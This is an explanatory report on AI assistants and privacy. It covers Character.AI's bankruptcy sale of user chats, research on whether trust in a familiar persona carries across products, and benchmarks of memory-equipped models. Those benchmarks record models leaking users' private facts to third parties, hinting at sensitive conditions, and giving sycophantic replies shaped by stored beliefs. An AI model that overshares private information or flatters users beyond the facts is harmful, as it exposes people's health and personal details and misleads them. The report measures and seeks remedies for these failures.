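The Trustee's office asked for a privacy ombudsman, who would independently advise the court on which data the company could sell and on what terms. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, and on 30 October the judge encouraged, but did not require, an appointment. The Trustee appointed an ombudsman on 18 November.

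Later that month, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that more than 21 million US accounts are involved, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some of them with characters posing as therapists. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

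The attorneys general argued that the terms would not make the buyer follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and that the buyer could pass the data on without telling anyone. They also objected that the bidder was anonymous. Its owners had set it up the day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved it as the opening bidder only on condition that its backer be disclosed. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

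Character.AI answered part of the objection in its December announcement. The company says the deal is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will continue to run the service, and that no accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, will transfer. That exclusion may miss children who registered as adults. The company also says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but it does not mention any duty to honor deletion requests or any limit on resale.

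Leaving the minors' accounts out of the sale would not necessarily remove what the company had already built from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that the company trains its models on users' conversations, and that models can retain personal information from their training data. The models are part of the sale. Jones cites two earlier cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered WW International, a weight-loss company, and Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy models and algorithms as well as the data behind them. For similar reasons, the attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data.

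Spencer Fane, a US law firm, warns that even a court-approved sale of this kind may not override the GDPR or California's privacy law, and that a buyer could still face enforcement if the data was originally collected or transferred unlawfully. The bankruptcy court scheduled its hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

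## Does a familiar character carry trust from one setting into another?

Users who believed a Character.AI chatbot's promise of confidentiality trusted a character about something only the company controlled. A persona that appears in several products can lead users to make a similar mistake. For example, someone who has learned to trust the assistant in her messaging app may trust a shopping assistant with the same name and voice before she has any reason to.

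The closest experiments, most of them from before 2022, used robots and smart speakers. They suggest that people trust an assistant more when both its character and its memory carry over from one setting to another. The evidence that a familiar character alone increases trust is much weaker.

### One character in several bodies

Researchers call the movement of an artificial character between devices *agent migration*. Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, studied how a designer can match characters to bodies. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions*, trace the field's four current terms for these arrangements to that work.

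| Arrangement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one | One character in one body | A robot receptionist that exists only at its desk |
| One-for-all | One character controls several bodies | One assistant running every robot in a hotel |
| Re-embodiment | A character moves from one body to another | A home assistant that reappears in the car |
| Co-embodiment | Two or more characters share a body | A speaker that offers two different assistants |

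An assistant like Alexa is technically closest to one-for-all, since it runs on many devices at once. To Ana, who uses one product at a time, it would feel more like re-embodiment.

Luria and colleagues had people act out scenes with robots and voice assistants. *Robot Embodiment & Re-Embodiment*, a poster from the same research group (Zimmerman, Steinfeld and colleagues), describes 18 participants and four scenes: getting a driver's license photo, checking on work from home, a hospital follow-up and a ride in a self-driving car. Participants were comfortable with characters that changed bodies, and found that this made the service smoother. They were less comfortable when a task needed expertise or concentration, as in the hospital scene, where the same character was the receptionist and then the X-ray technician. Co-embodiment, in which several characters share one body, confused people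 more.

Reig, Luria and colleagues (2021) followed up on this unease in *Social Robots in Service Contexts* by having 197 people read illustrated stories online. In one story, a robot named Bob takes a passenger's ticket at the airport gate. Some participants then saw Bob reappear on the seat-back screen, and others saw Bob become the co-pilot. Participants rated how much they agreed that Bob should not do both jobs, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.10 for the screen and 0.00 for the cockpit. Both versions had a robot co-pilot, so an objection to robots flying planes does not by itself explain the difference. But 0.00 is neutral, and participants rated Bob about equally competent in both versions.

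The stories made the change of job obvious. It can be much less obvious in a shopping app, because the chat box looks the same whether the assistant is discussing panic attacks or pillows.

People can also be comfortable with a character without trusting it more. In *Not Some Random Agent* (Reig, Luria and colleagues, 2020), 48 people acted out visits to a clinic, a department store and a hotel. They tried three kinds of assistant: a single character belonging to the business, a separate business character for each customer, and a personal "Life Agent" that followed its user everywhere. Twenty-two participants were most comfortable with the Life Agent, 13 with the single business character and five with the separate ones. But participants rated the Life Agent as less trustworthy than the single business character, though the ratings did not differ much overall.

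Some people suspected that an assistant that handled every kind of task would not be especially good at any of them. Nine people raised doubts about expertise at the clinic, compared with two at the hotel. One would trust a Life Agent with a routine health problem but wanted a second opinion on "mystery ailments".

### The staged job interview

*Migratable AI* (Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues, 2020), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports the experiment closest to Ana's situation. The experiment varied the character and the memory separately by randomly assigning 72 people to four groups of 18, in which both carried over between devices, only the memory did, only the character did, or neither did.

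Each participant interacted with three devices before a staged job interview. In a room set up as a home, an Alexa device went over the day's schedule and learned the participant's name and how they felt about the interview. A mobile robot then met them at reception, asked what they liked to drink and led them to a waiting area. There, an assistant on a smart TV talked with them until the interviewer arrived.

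When the character carried over, the robot and the TV used the home assistant's voice and its round, panda-like face. When the memory carried over, the robot greeted participants by name, already had the reason for their visit and acknowledged how they felt, and the TV offered the drink they had chosen. Without the memory, each device had to ask again.

The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and a game. In the game, the participant and each device had four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each if given to the other player. The behavioral trust score is the number of tokens a participant gave plus the number they expected to receive, divided by the maximum possible total. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference. "Social presence" is roughly the feeling of being with someone.

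| Average score (0 to 1) | Memory carried over | Memory not carried over | Character carried over | Character not carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | 0.668* | 0.611 | 0.666* | 0.613 |
| Behavioral trust | 0.497* | 0.329 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| Competence | 0.721* | 0.647 | 0.719* | 0.649 |
| Likeability | 0.777* | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Social presence | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.613* | 0.530 |

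Memory and character appear to raise rated trust by about the same amount, though only memory had a reliable effect on the game. But each average in the table combines two groups, and the group that kept both memory and character is included in both "carried over" averages. That group scored significantly higher than each of the other three on both measures of trust.

Based on the published averages and p-values, the group with both character and memory scored an estimated 0.72 for rated trust, and the other three groups about 0.61. In the game, the estimated scores were about 0.6 for both, 0.4 for memory alone, 0.35 for neither and 0.3 for character alone. A familiar face and voice without the memory seem to have added almost nothing. The researchers did not formally test whether character and memory reinforce each other, but these estimates suggest that they do.

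The participants' comments fit this pattern. One person who had both the character and the memory said that being familiar with Alexa "allowed me to trust Receptionist and TV agent". Another, who had only the character, said it "didn't feel that my agent was there". In the memory-only group, one participant stopped trusting Alexa, the first device, after finding that the receptionist knew what they had told Alexa.

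The groups were small, the participants' average age was 24, and each session lasted about 45 minutes, which is too short to show the effect of an attachment built over weeks. Participants whose information did not carry over also had to answer some questions twice, so part of the apparent benefit of memory may be that it spared people the repetition. The information was also fairly harmless, and people might react more warmly to a robot that knows they are nervous about an interview than to one that knows about their panic attacks.

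Tejwani, Katz and Breazeal (2021), in a follow-up also titled *Migratable AI*, used software to read emotions from video of the participants' faces. Joy was highest when both character and memory carried over (0.274) and lowest when only memory did (0.188). Anger was highest when only memory carried over (0.216), compared with 0.157 when neither did. The paper reports these differences as significant, but its test statistics, 7.56 for joy and 3.16 for anger, are below 7.81, the usual threshold for a comparison of four groups. The participants' complaints are better evidence than the face readings that people dislike finding their information with an unfamiliar character.

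### Ana in the shopping app

Trust can also carry over between tasks within a single product. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults use a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right. They estimated this again after each of ten trials, when they saw the correct answer.

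Participants whose final estimate in one task was 10 points higher began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

The paper treats any carryover between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who knows nothing else about an assistant can reasonably take success at one task as weak evidence that it is well made. Knowing which abilities go together is harder. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people using a model's right or wrong answers to predict where else it would succeed. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people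 misjudged those models' strengths.

Suppose the messaging assistant has helped Ana through several panic attacks, and she now rates its reliability at 90 out of 100 rather than 50. She then asks the shopping assistant which supplement will help her sleep. If trust carried over between apps at the rate found in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, she would rate the shopping assistant's reliability 12 to 16 points higher than she otherwise would.

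Ana knows the assistant is patient at two in the morning and gives sensible advice about breathing, but that is little evidence that it can compare supplements. In the shopping app, it may rely on the sellers' own product descriptions. It may also be unable to see the chat where she mentioned her medication, and because the character is familiar, she may not think to mention it again.

The shopping assistant may also be able to place an order, and Ana's conversations about panic attacks gave her no practice at judging whether it should. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, points out that when an agent can send an email or change a file, users have to judge whether it should have acted, as well as whether the result is correct.

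The shop also makes money when Ana buys something, and it may earn more from one supplement than another. Sometimes the best advice would be to buy neither. In the messaging app, the assistant had nothing to gain from recommending one breathing exercise over another. Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after every trial, but Ana may never find out that a cheaper or safer product was available, so she could go on trusting the recommendations for a long time.

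People can trust an assistant's ability, its integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles) or its benevolence (whether it serves the user's interests). In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured all three kinds of trust among 270 US Reddit users who saw an AI assistant next to a post. Participants who found the assistant more humanlike also rated its benevolence higher. Humanlikeness had no reliable link to trust in its ability or integrity once the researchers accounted for how intelligent it seemed. This is a correlation from one brief encounter. But if it holds for Ana, the familiar character would mainly strengthen her belief that the assistant serves her interests, which is the belief she has most reason to question in a shop.

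### What recent studies have not tested

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed people from one language-model product to another and measured whether their trust or willingness to disclose carried over. Biswas and colleagues used scripted answers in a single interface. Mao and colleagues used a single page where the assistant displayed either one function or three (summarizing, tagging topics and checking facts). Participants who saw three functions considered the assistant more versatile but did not reliably trust it more, so adding functions may not be enough to raise trust.

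The research on disclosure is further from Ana's case. In *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of AI companions with virtual bodies, several participants expected people to share more with a companion that looked human. One explained that people tell a real friend more than "a voice on your phone". These are predictions about a change of body, not a change of product. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of people who used general chatbots for mental health, warns that users may infer from a chatbot's humanlike manner that they have the protections a licensed professional would owe them. Ana could make this mistake in the messaging app and repeat it in the shop, but no one has tested whether people do this.

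Trust in a character may not extend to the product around it. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a study of two characters in one robot, builds on earlier work showing that people can trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees. Ana might trust the assistant and still be wary of the shop. Researchers experimenting on real products would need to ask about trust in the assistant and in the product separately, and check whether people relied on the assistant more where it was more accurate.

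### The case for one recognizable character

Giving each product its own character would remove some protections along with the familiar name and voice. A user who knows how an assistant expresses doubt, or when it tends to refuse, can use that knowledge in the next product if the assistant behaves the same way there. A shared name also makes it easier to see which company is responsible. Reig and colleagues (2021) summarize customer service research finding that customers want a "single face" rather than different people for sales and service.

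Giving one connected system several names can mislead people. Ana, for example, had no warning that a shopping assistant with a different name shared the messaging app's memory. The MIT participants who lost trust were reacting to the same arrangement, in which unfamiliar characters turned out to share their information. A single character would at least have made the connection visible to them.

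Giving AI assistants separate names may not stop distrust from spreading between them. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw one AI system behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. The effect was weaker when the wrongdoer was human. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) suggests that people may find it harder to distinguish one AI from the rest. If a company's shopping assistant caused a scandal, users might also lose trust in its messaging assistant, even if the two had different names.

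When products share a name, users may not be able to tell who controls the one they are using. Ana could know that Microsoft makes Copilot without knowing whether she is in her personal account or the one her employer controls.

A company could keep the same character across its products and tell users what differs in each one. Reig and colleagues (2020) suggest that a personal assistant entering a clinic could tell the user that it is acquiring new expertise. They also suggest giving some high-risk jobs to a dedicated robot instead. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users how reliable the assistant is at each kind of task. Ana's shopping app could tell her at the start that it can place orders, that it cannot see her health chats and that the shop profits from what she buys. Neither team tested whether such notices work, and a warning in a familiar, friendly voice might make her feel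 more reassured than cautious.

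## How often do disclosures made in one setting surface in another, and can that be prevented?

In laboratory tests, assistants with memory often bring a fact from one part of a person's life into another where it does not belong. It is unknown how often this happens in everyday use, because the tests rely on invented users, and some include only questions chosen to cause the failure. The surest way to prevent it is to keep the fact out of the model's context window, but then the assistant cannot use the fact when it would help.

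### A true statement in the wrong email

Suppose Ana asks the assistant in her office software to write to her manager asking to move Thursday's presentation to the following week. The draft proposes a new date and explains that she has been having panic attacks. This is true, and Ana told the assistant about the attacks herself.

The draft would still breach her privacy under *contextual integrity*, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. Ana's doctor can therefore tell a specialist about the panic attacks without breaching her privacy. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, labels each flow of information with the theory's five elements, which help compare what Ana did with what the draft would do.

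| Element | Ana's original message | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Ana | The assistant, in Ana's name |
| Recipient | The assistant in her messaging app | Her manager |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle (the terms of sharing) | In confidence, to get help | None that Ana agreed to |

If Ana were instead emailing the same manager to ask for time off for treatment, she might want the assistant to mention the panic attacks. A list of forbidden topics therefore can't solve the problem, because whether the assistant should mention a fact also depends on the task.

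A memory can cause trouble even if the assistant never reveals it to a third party. The assistant could bring up the panic attacks while Ana is comparing car insurance, which may upset her even if nobody else can see her screen. The memory could also change the assistant's advice without being mentioned. If Ana asks whether to apply for a job that involves public speaking, the assistant might steer her away from it without giving the reason. She would have little chance to object because she wouldn't know the memory had influenced the advice.

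*Silent influence* of this kind becomes visible only by comparing replies written with and without the memory. *It Takes Two* (2026), a paper on training models to respect contextual integrity, expresses the ideal as an equation:

P(reply | allowed facts, disallowed facts, task) = P(reply | allowed facts, task)

Adding facts that don't belong in a task should not change the probability of any possible reply. A model that met this condition would avoid all three failures, provided someone had correctly identified which facts belong in the task.

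### What models tell third parties

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) used *CIMemories*, a benchmark from Meta, to test whether models reveal information to third parties that they should not. They used software to invent 10 people, with an average of 147 attributes each, in areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. They also wrote 49 seed tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying for a loan from a bank officer. After they discarded unsuitable pairings of people and tasks, each person had about 46 tasks.

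To decide which attributes belonged in which message, the researchers had GPT-5 judge every pairing ten times from each of three viewpoints: someone very protective of their privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They scored a pairing only if all the judgments agreed. On average, a task had about 7 attributes that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out. The judgments conflicted on the remaining 56 or so.

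Each model received all of a person's memories and wrote the message. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which attributes the message revealed. Mireshghallah and colleagues calculated two scores from its answers, using R(*y*, *a*), which equals 1 if message *y* reveals attribute *a* and 0 otherwise.

Violation@*n* = average over *a* of [maximum over *t* and *y* of R(*y*, *a*)]

Completeness = average over *t* of [average over *a* of R(*y*, *a*)]

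Violations are averaged over every attribute that at least one task should leave out. For each attribute, the maximum is taken over all the tasks *t* that should leave it out and the *n* replies to each, so revealing the attribute in any one of those replies counts as a violation. Completeness is averaged over the tasks and the attributes that each one needs. A model that revealed nothing would have no violations but a completeness of zero.

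GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. If nearly all of a person's 147 attributes count toward the score, GPT-5 revealed about 14 of them to the wrong recipient after one run of the 40 tasks, and about 37 after five.

The score cannot fall as replies accumulate, because one slip counts permanently. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain this with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that one reply reveals an attribute and *n* is the number of replies. If *p* is 10%, the chance of two replies without a slip is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of at least one slip is 19%. After five replies it is 41%. Even if *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one slip in 100 replies is 63%.

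The formula assumes that *p* is the same each time. If every attribute had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each run of the 40 tasks, five runs would have revealed about 40% of them. The actual figure was 25.1%, which suggests that some attributes leak repeatedly while others rarely do. Because 25.1% is still far above 9.6%, a company that tested each task only once would miss many of the leaks.

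The other models' results varied widely.

| Model | Violations, five runs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding violations and giving complete answers. GPT-4o had the fewest violations and the lowest completeness, while Qwen3 32B had the most violations and nearly the highest completeness. But GPT-5 did better than o3, Llama, Gemini and Mistral on both measures, so a model doesn't always have to reveal more to be more useful.

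Many violations involved facts from the right area of life but in too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14.3% of those it didn't. Other violations are harder to explain, such as a message giving a landlord the date the writer's nursing license was suspended and another informing an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus. GPT-5 also revealed more as the researchers added unsuitable facts to its memory, although the number of useful facts stayed the same. An assistant that has stored years of Ana's remarks would have more facts it could wrongly disclose than one she started using last week.

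The people and tasks are invented, and each test is a single message that the user has no chance to read and correct. GPT-5 also helped define the correct answers it was later scored against. On the other hand, the checker counted an attribute only if the message stated it in full, so the scores leave out hints.

### Newer models still give hints

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' replies hint at sensitive facts in a user's stored memories. They gave five recent models memories about invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or debt. The models then answered routine requests about hotels, travel, meals or work schedules. A separate model read each reply and made up to three guesses about the user's private attributes.

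For example, a reply might never mention diabetes but ask the hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Clues to insomnia included a request for blackout curtains and a room far from the elevators. Ana's assistant might ask that she present first and sit near the door.

The researchers counted a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute. They also ran the same requests without the sensitive records and subtracted the correct guesses the guesser still made. In the table, the "privacy prompt" is an added instruction not to overshare and to include only what the recipient needs.

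| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, three of the five models almost never stated the secret, but the guesser could still work it out in 16% to 25% of cases. Neither more reasoning nor removing the name of the condition from the memory reliably reduced the hints. GPT-6.1 Sol produced nearly as many hints when its records listed only glucose monitors and insulin.

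These figures may overstate what a real recipient would notice. Huang and colleagues describe the recipient as "honest-but-curious", but they instructed the guessing model to act as an adversary and infer private attributes. A hotel clerk handling fifty bookings is unlikely to try as hard, though Ana's manager, who sees her every day, might need fewer clues. Some users would also want a room with a refrigerator, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has one without mentioning medicine, or check with the user before sending anything revealing.

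An assistant that can search a person's mail and files has more opportunities to disclose something. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Google Docs and WhatsApp. An agent here is a model combined with software that lets it take actions. In one task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra included details from a job candidate's background check in an update to the hiring manager.

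The agents leaked protected information in between 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) and 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of tasks. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. The agents were much better at withholding obvious secrets than ordinary personal details. On average, they leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time.

Guo and colleagues designed these tasks as a stress test. They collected patterns from earlier leaks and wrote instructions that made oversharing more likely without asking for it, such as a request for a briefing that the reader could follow without other documents. People make such requests at work, but they are much more common in these tasks than in an ordinary week. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also simulated office work and found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%. Agents that were better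 at their tasks often had more violations.

Memory can also make leaks more likely over time. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulated a long series of exchanges between a user's agent and a support agent. When the user's agent ran on Mistral Small 4, agents without memory sometimes leaked more at first. By about the 35th session, agents with memory were leaking more, and they still were at the end. A test of only a few conversations could therefore make memory look safer than it is.

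### When a memory affects Ana's own answers

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for two failures in conversations between the assistant and the user, with no third party involved. *Cross-domain leakage* means that a memory from one area of life wrongly appears in, or shapes, a reply about another. *Sycophancy* here means that a stored belief or trait leads the assistant to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. For example, if Ana had once said that coffee has nothing to do with her panic attacks, a sycophantic reply about common triggers might leave out caffeine.

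PersistBench has 500 samples, each with a set of memories and a question. Of these, 200 test leakage and 200 test sycophancy. The other 100 ask for something that a memory would help with, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring memory. The researchers ran 18 models and used another model to score the replies.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
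| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers searched for samples that would make models fail, so these rates don't measure how often users run into such failures. For each sample, a model wrote a set of memories and a question, three other models answered, and a judge scored how badly they failed. The researchers then generated variations on the samples that caused the worst failures. They tried the most effective samples on three further models, added some harmless memories, and had people check that each sample was realistic.

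The scoring also raises the figures, because each model answered each leakage and sycophancy question three times and failed if any of the three replies was bad. For a model with a leakage rate of 53%, the share of bad replies would be about 22% if every question were equally risky and the replies were independent. It would be closer to 53% if the model failed the same questions every time.

Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the sycophancy samples closely reflect realistic use and approximate the risk in deployed products. People may well ask such questions, but the same search selected the samples, so the 97.8% figure does not measure how often ordinary answers flatter the user. Studies using real users' histories are a better guide to that rate.

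The benchmark is more informative about why leaks happen. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between samples, leakage failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous rate. Models therefore failed mostly when a memory seemed related to the question. The failure rate was highest, at 61%, when the memory was about education and the question was about health. For example, when Ana asks how a drug works, an assistant might bring up that she failed chemistry at school.

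Turning memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. The failure rate was highest for questions about money (98.6%) and lowest for questions about health (88.9%).

The software that selects memories causes part of the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems tend to return something even when nothing stored is relevant, and that models then give it too much weight. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether models drop a user's personal preferences when writing formal messages. Models that applied preferences more often where they belonged also applied them more often where they didn't, so they seemed to adjust personalization as a whole rather than by context. That may explain why GPT-4o leaked relatively little in both CIMemories and PersistBench but was also poor at using memories that would have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can leak little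 and still use memory well.

### Have current models improved?

The models in PersistBench date from 2025 or earlier. No one appears to have published results on it for the leading commercial models of late 2026, but two later studies have reused its samples.

*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested four models, only one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, was in the original study. Leakage was 9.5% for MiniMax-M3, 37% for Kimi K2.6, 44% for Qwen3.7-Max and 64% for GPT-OSS-120B. Sycophancy ranged from 31% to 50%, which looks like a large improvement on a median of 97.8%.

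Most of that improvement may come from differences in method. Liu and Ding used a different judge and only 122 of the sycophancy samples, and they appear to have scored one reply per sample. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, and Pulipaka and colleagues found a sycophancy rate of 96.5%, while Liu and Ding found 45.9%. The model's leakage rate was nearly the same in both studies, so the lower leakage of MiniMax-M3 is more likely to be real.

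*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them identical or closely related to those in the original study. Before any remedy, leakage averaged 56.2% and sycophancy 96.5%, close to the earlier medians.

A different test provides better evidence of progress. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) measured sycophancy in personal agents that keep memories, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. Using the same agent software, GPT-5.5 scored between 68.5 and 87.5 across four sets of tests, and GPT-6 Sol scored between 11.0 and 19.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.5 or higher on all four. Sycophancy caused by memory therefore isn't inevitable, but users can't assume that every recent assistant has overcome it.

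### Instructions and labels

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-5, the strictest of which called for the absolute minimum of personal information. The cautious prompts reduced violations but also reduced completeness, because GPT-5 wrote less about everything.

Huang and colleagues had more success with newer models. Their privacy prompt cut the rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol stated a secret from 10.3% to zero, while the share of replies that met all the task's requirements barely changed, from 95.1% to 94.8%. Newer models may be better at following such an instruction, but the tasks were also easier. Most required only a scheduling or dietary constraint, whereas each message in CIMemories required about seven facts. Many of the hints also remained even with the prompt.

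In PersistBench, a prompt telling models to ignore memories by default reduced both leakage and sycophancy but made the models less helpful. The best balance came from a prompt that software had refined using examples of failures. This prompt asked models to separate directly relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat a user's opinions as fact. The software used 60 of the benchmark's own samples, so the prompt may work less well on other questions.

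Another approach is to organize the memories, which assistants often give the model as one long list. Hannoon and colleagues had a model sort the list under headings such as "Health", "Employment" and "Finance", adding new headings where necessary. The assistant's model still read every memory, but with a label showing which area of life it came from. This reduced leakage for all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and slightly improved the use of helpful memories, but hardly changed sycophancy.

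Headings work best when a memory clearly belongs to one area. If Ana's panic attacks come on before presentations, they concern both her health and her work, and filing them under "Employment" could make the office assistant more likely to mention them. Each sample also had at most 16 memories, far fewer than an assistant might collect over several years.

### Choosing which memories the model reads

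A stronger remedy is to remove memories before the model reads them. The table compares the headings with several removal methods, using PersistBench samples. The studies used different models and judges, so only the change within each row is reliable.

| Remedy | Leakage, before and after | Failure to use helpful memories, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict search | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% | Pulipaka and colleagues |
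| Moderately strict search | 56% → 24% | 23% → 71% | Hannoon and colleagues |
| A second model chooses | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| Headings only | 56% → 47% | 23% → 21% | Hannoon and colleagues |
| Detailed filter, Qwen3.7-Max | 44% → 14.5% | 0% → 0% | Liu and Ding |

The search method converts each memory and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps only memories similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, leakage disappeared and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the models used almost none of the helpful memories. Similarity is a poor test of whether a memory should be used. "Ana takes a sedative at night" may not resemble a question about an early flight, though it matters to the answer. Her belief that coffee is harmless closely resembles a question about panic attacks and caffeine, but could distort the answer.

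Liu and Ding's filter uses more detailed questions. In their example, a user has owned bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, this memory is a reason to skip the basics. If the user asks what to invest in, the memory is background and not evidence that bitcoin is a good investment. If the user wants help with a resume, the memory is irrelevant.

The filter first uses a model to read the question and all the retrieved memories together. The model divides each memory into parts and labels each part, for example as fact or opinion, and as current or out of date. Fixed rules then determine whether each part may enter the prompt and for what purpose. These rules exclude an unverified belief if its status is unclear but keep a possible constraint.

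The filter reduced leakage from 37% to 22.5% for Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6 but did not help GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of questions, it also raised the rate at which the model failed to use a preference when it should have, from 14.7% to 20%. This harm was much smaller than that of the strict search, but it exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance.

Liu and Ding also tested whether removing a memory works better than rewording it. In one experiment, the model received every memory with a note on how much it should influence the answer, and 42.5% of replies leaked. When they kept the notes but removed the memories that should have had little influence, the rate fell to 25%. Changing only the section labels around the same memories made no reliable difference.

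Some memories mislead a model however the prompt presents them. When a stored claim contradicted evidence in the question, it misled the model 91.7% of the time without a filter and still 82% to 85% of the time with one, depending on the filter's version. The rate was zero when the model had no memory.

Filters also help with messages to third parties. *HEAMS* (2026) compared memory systems on 729 tasks. One system leaked something in 57.6% of them. When it recalled only what the task required, the rate fell to 31.8%, but the share of suitable facts it included also fell, from 63.1% to 57.5%. The share of replies that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9% to 46%. That share was 33.2% for an assistant with no memory and 29.1% for one that could read all of a person's memories.

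### Training a model to keep settings apart

Training could in principle teach a model to judge which facts are suitable to share, without a separate filter. *It Takes Two* describes a method called SelfCI, which starts with invented tasks where each fact is already marked as suitable or unsuitable to share. The model writes an explanation for each decision.

They then create two "teachers" from the same model. One reads the explanations for sharing, and the other reads the explanations for withholding. The model itself reads neither and learns to match both teachers' probabilities for each next word. Training reduces this quantity:

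λ × D(model, sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) × D(model, withholding teacher)

D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ sets the balance. The model learned to reveal too much when λ was 1 and left out necessary facts when λ was 0. The researchers chose 0.5, which favors words that are likely under both teachers.

Before training, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, revealed about 26% of attributes in the wrong place on the CIMemories benchmark after 48 tasks and five runs. After training, it revealed fewer than 5%. On tasks similar to its training data, it withheld everything it should in 85% of cases, up from 58%, while its score for sharing necessary facts fell from 66% to 64%.

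The improvement was smaller on a less familiar test that involved using tools, where leaks fell from 57% to 47%. The researchers trained only small models, on invented examples with clear labels. People often disagree about real disclosures, so someone would have to decide the right answers before training.

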